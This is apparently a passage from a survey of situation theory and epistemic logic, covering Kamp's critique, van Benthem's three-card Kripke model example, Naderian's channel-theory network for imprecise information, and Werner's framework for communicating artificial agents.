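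Kamp doubts how much the first idea explains. To understand "Whenever Pedro bought a donkey he didn't like, he sold it a week later", a hearer needs to know which period the speaker means, but it is hard to say which set of infons would make up the situation described. If a period of years, a glimpse of a cyclist and a game of cards are all situations, the notion may be too broad to explain anything. He regards the second idea as a lasting contribution, because logicians had not previously asked what it means for limited information to establish or refute a claim.

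Logicians who study knowledge mostly still use Kripke models, but the worlds in them are small. Van Benthem calls them "light" in *The Art of Modeling* and gives an example with one red, one white and one blue card. Three players hold one card each and see only their own. The model has six worlds, one for each deal.

1. Player 2 asks player 1, "Do you have the blue card?" If the question is sincere, player 2 does not have it. This removes two deals, and player 1 now knows who has which card.
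2. Player 1 truthfully answers "No". This removes two more deals, and player 2 now knows too.
3. Player 3, who has the blue card, learned nothing from either step about who has red and who has white. Two deals remain for player 3, but player 3 knows that the others know.

Each of these worlds settles where three cards are and nothing else, so it describes a small part of the physical world.

Naderian wants to use situation theory and channel theory as a general framework for information that is imprecise, uncertain, vague, incomplete or inconsistent, such as the blurred pictures and inexact distance measurements a robot might have to act on. Most existing methods start from one theory, such as probability or standard logic, and extend it. Naderian instead proposes a network in which each node is a different model of information and Barwise and Seligman's channels translate between the nodes.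 Possible-worlds models could be among the nodes, since the worlds and the sentences true at them form a classification, so the network could connect these models with others without having to replace them.

Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, combines the two traditions for artificial agents that communicate and cooperate. The essay, which Werner adapted from earlier work, lets the relations between Kripke's worlds change over time and uses possible situations to describe what an agent does not yet know about the state of the world. It treats uncertainty about other agents' plans separately, because an agent that knew everything about its surroundings could still be unsure what the others intended. Werner credits Barwise with providing a basis for explaining what the agents' messages refer to.
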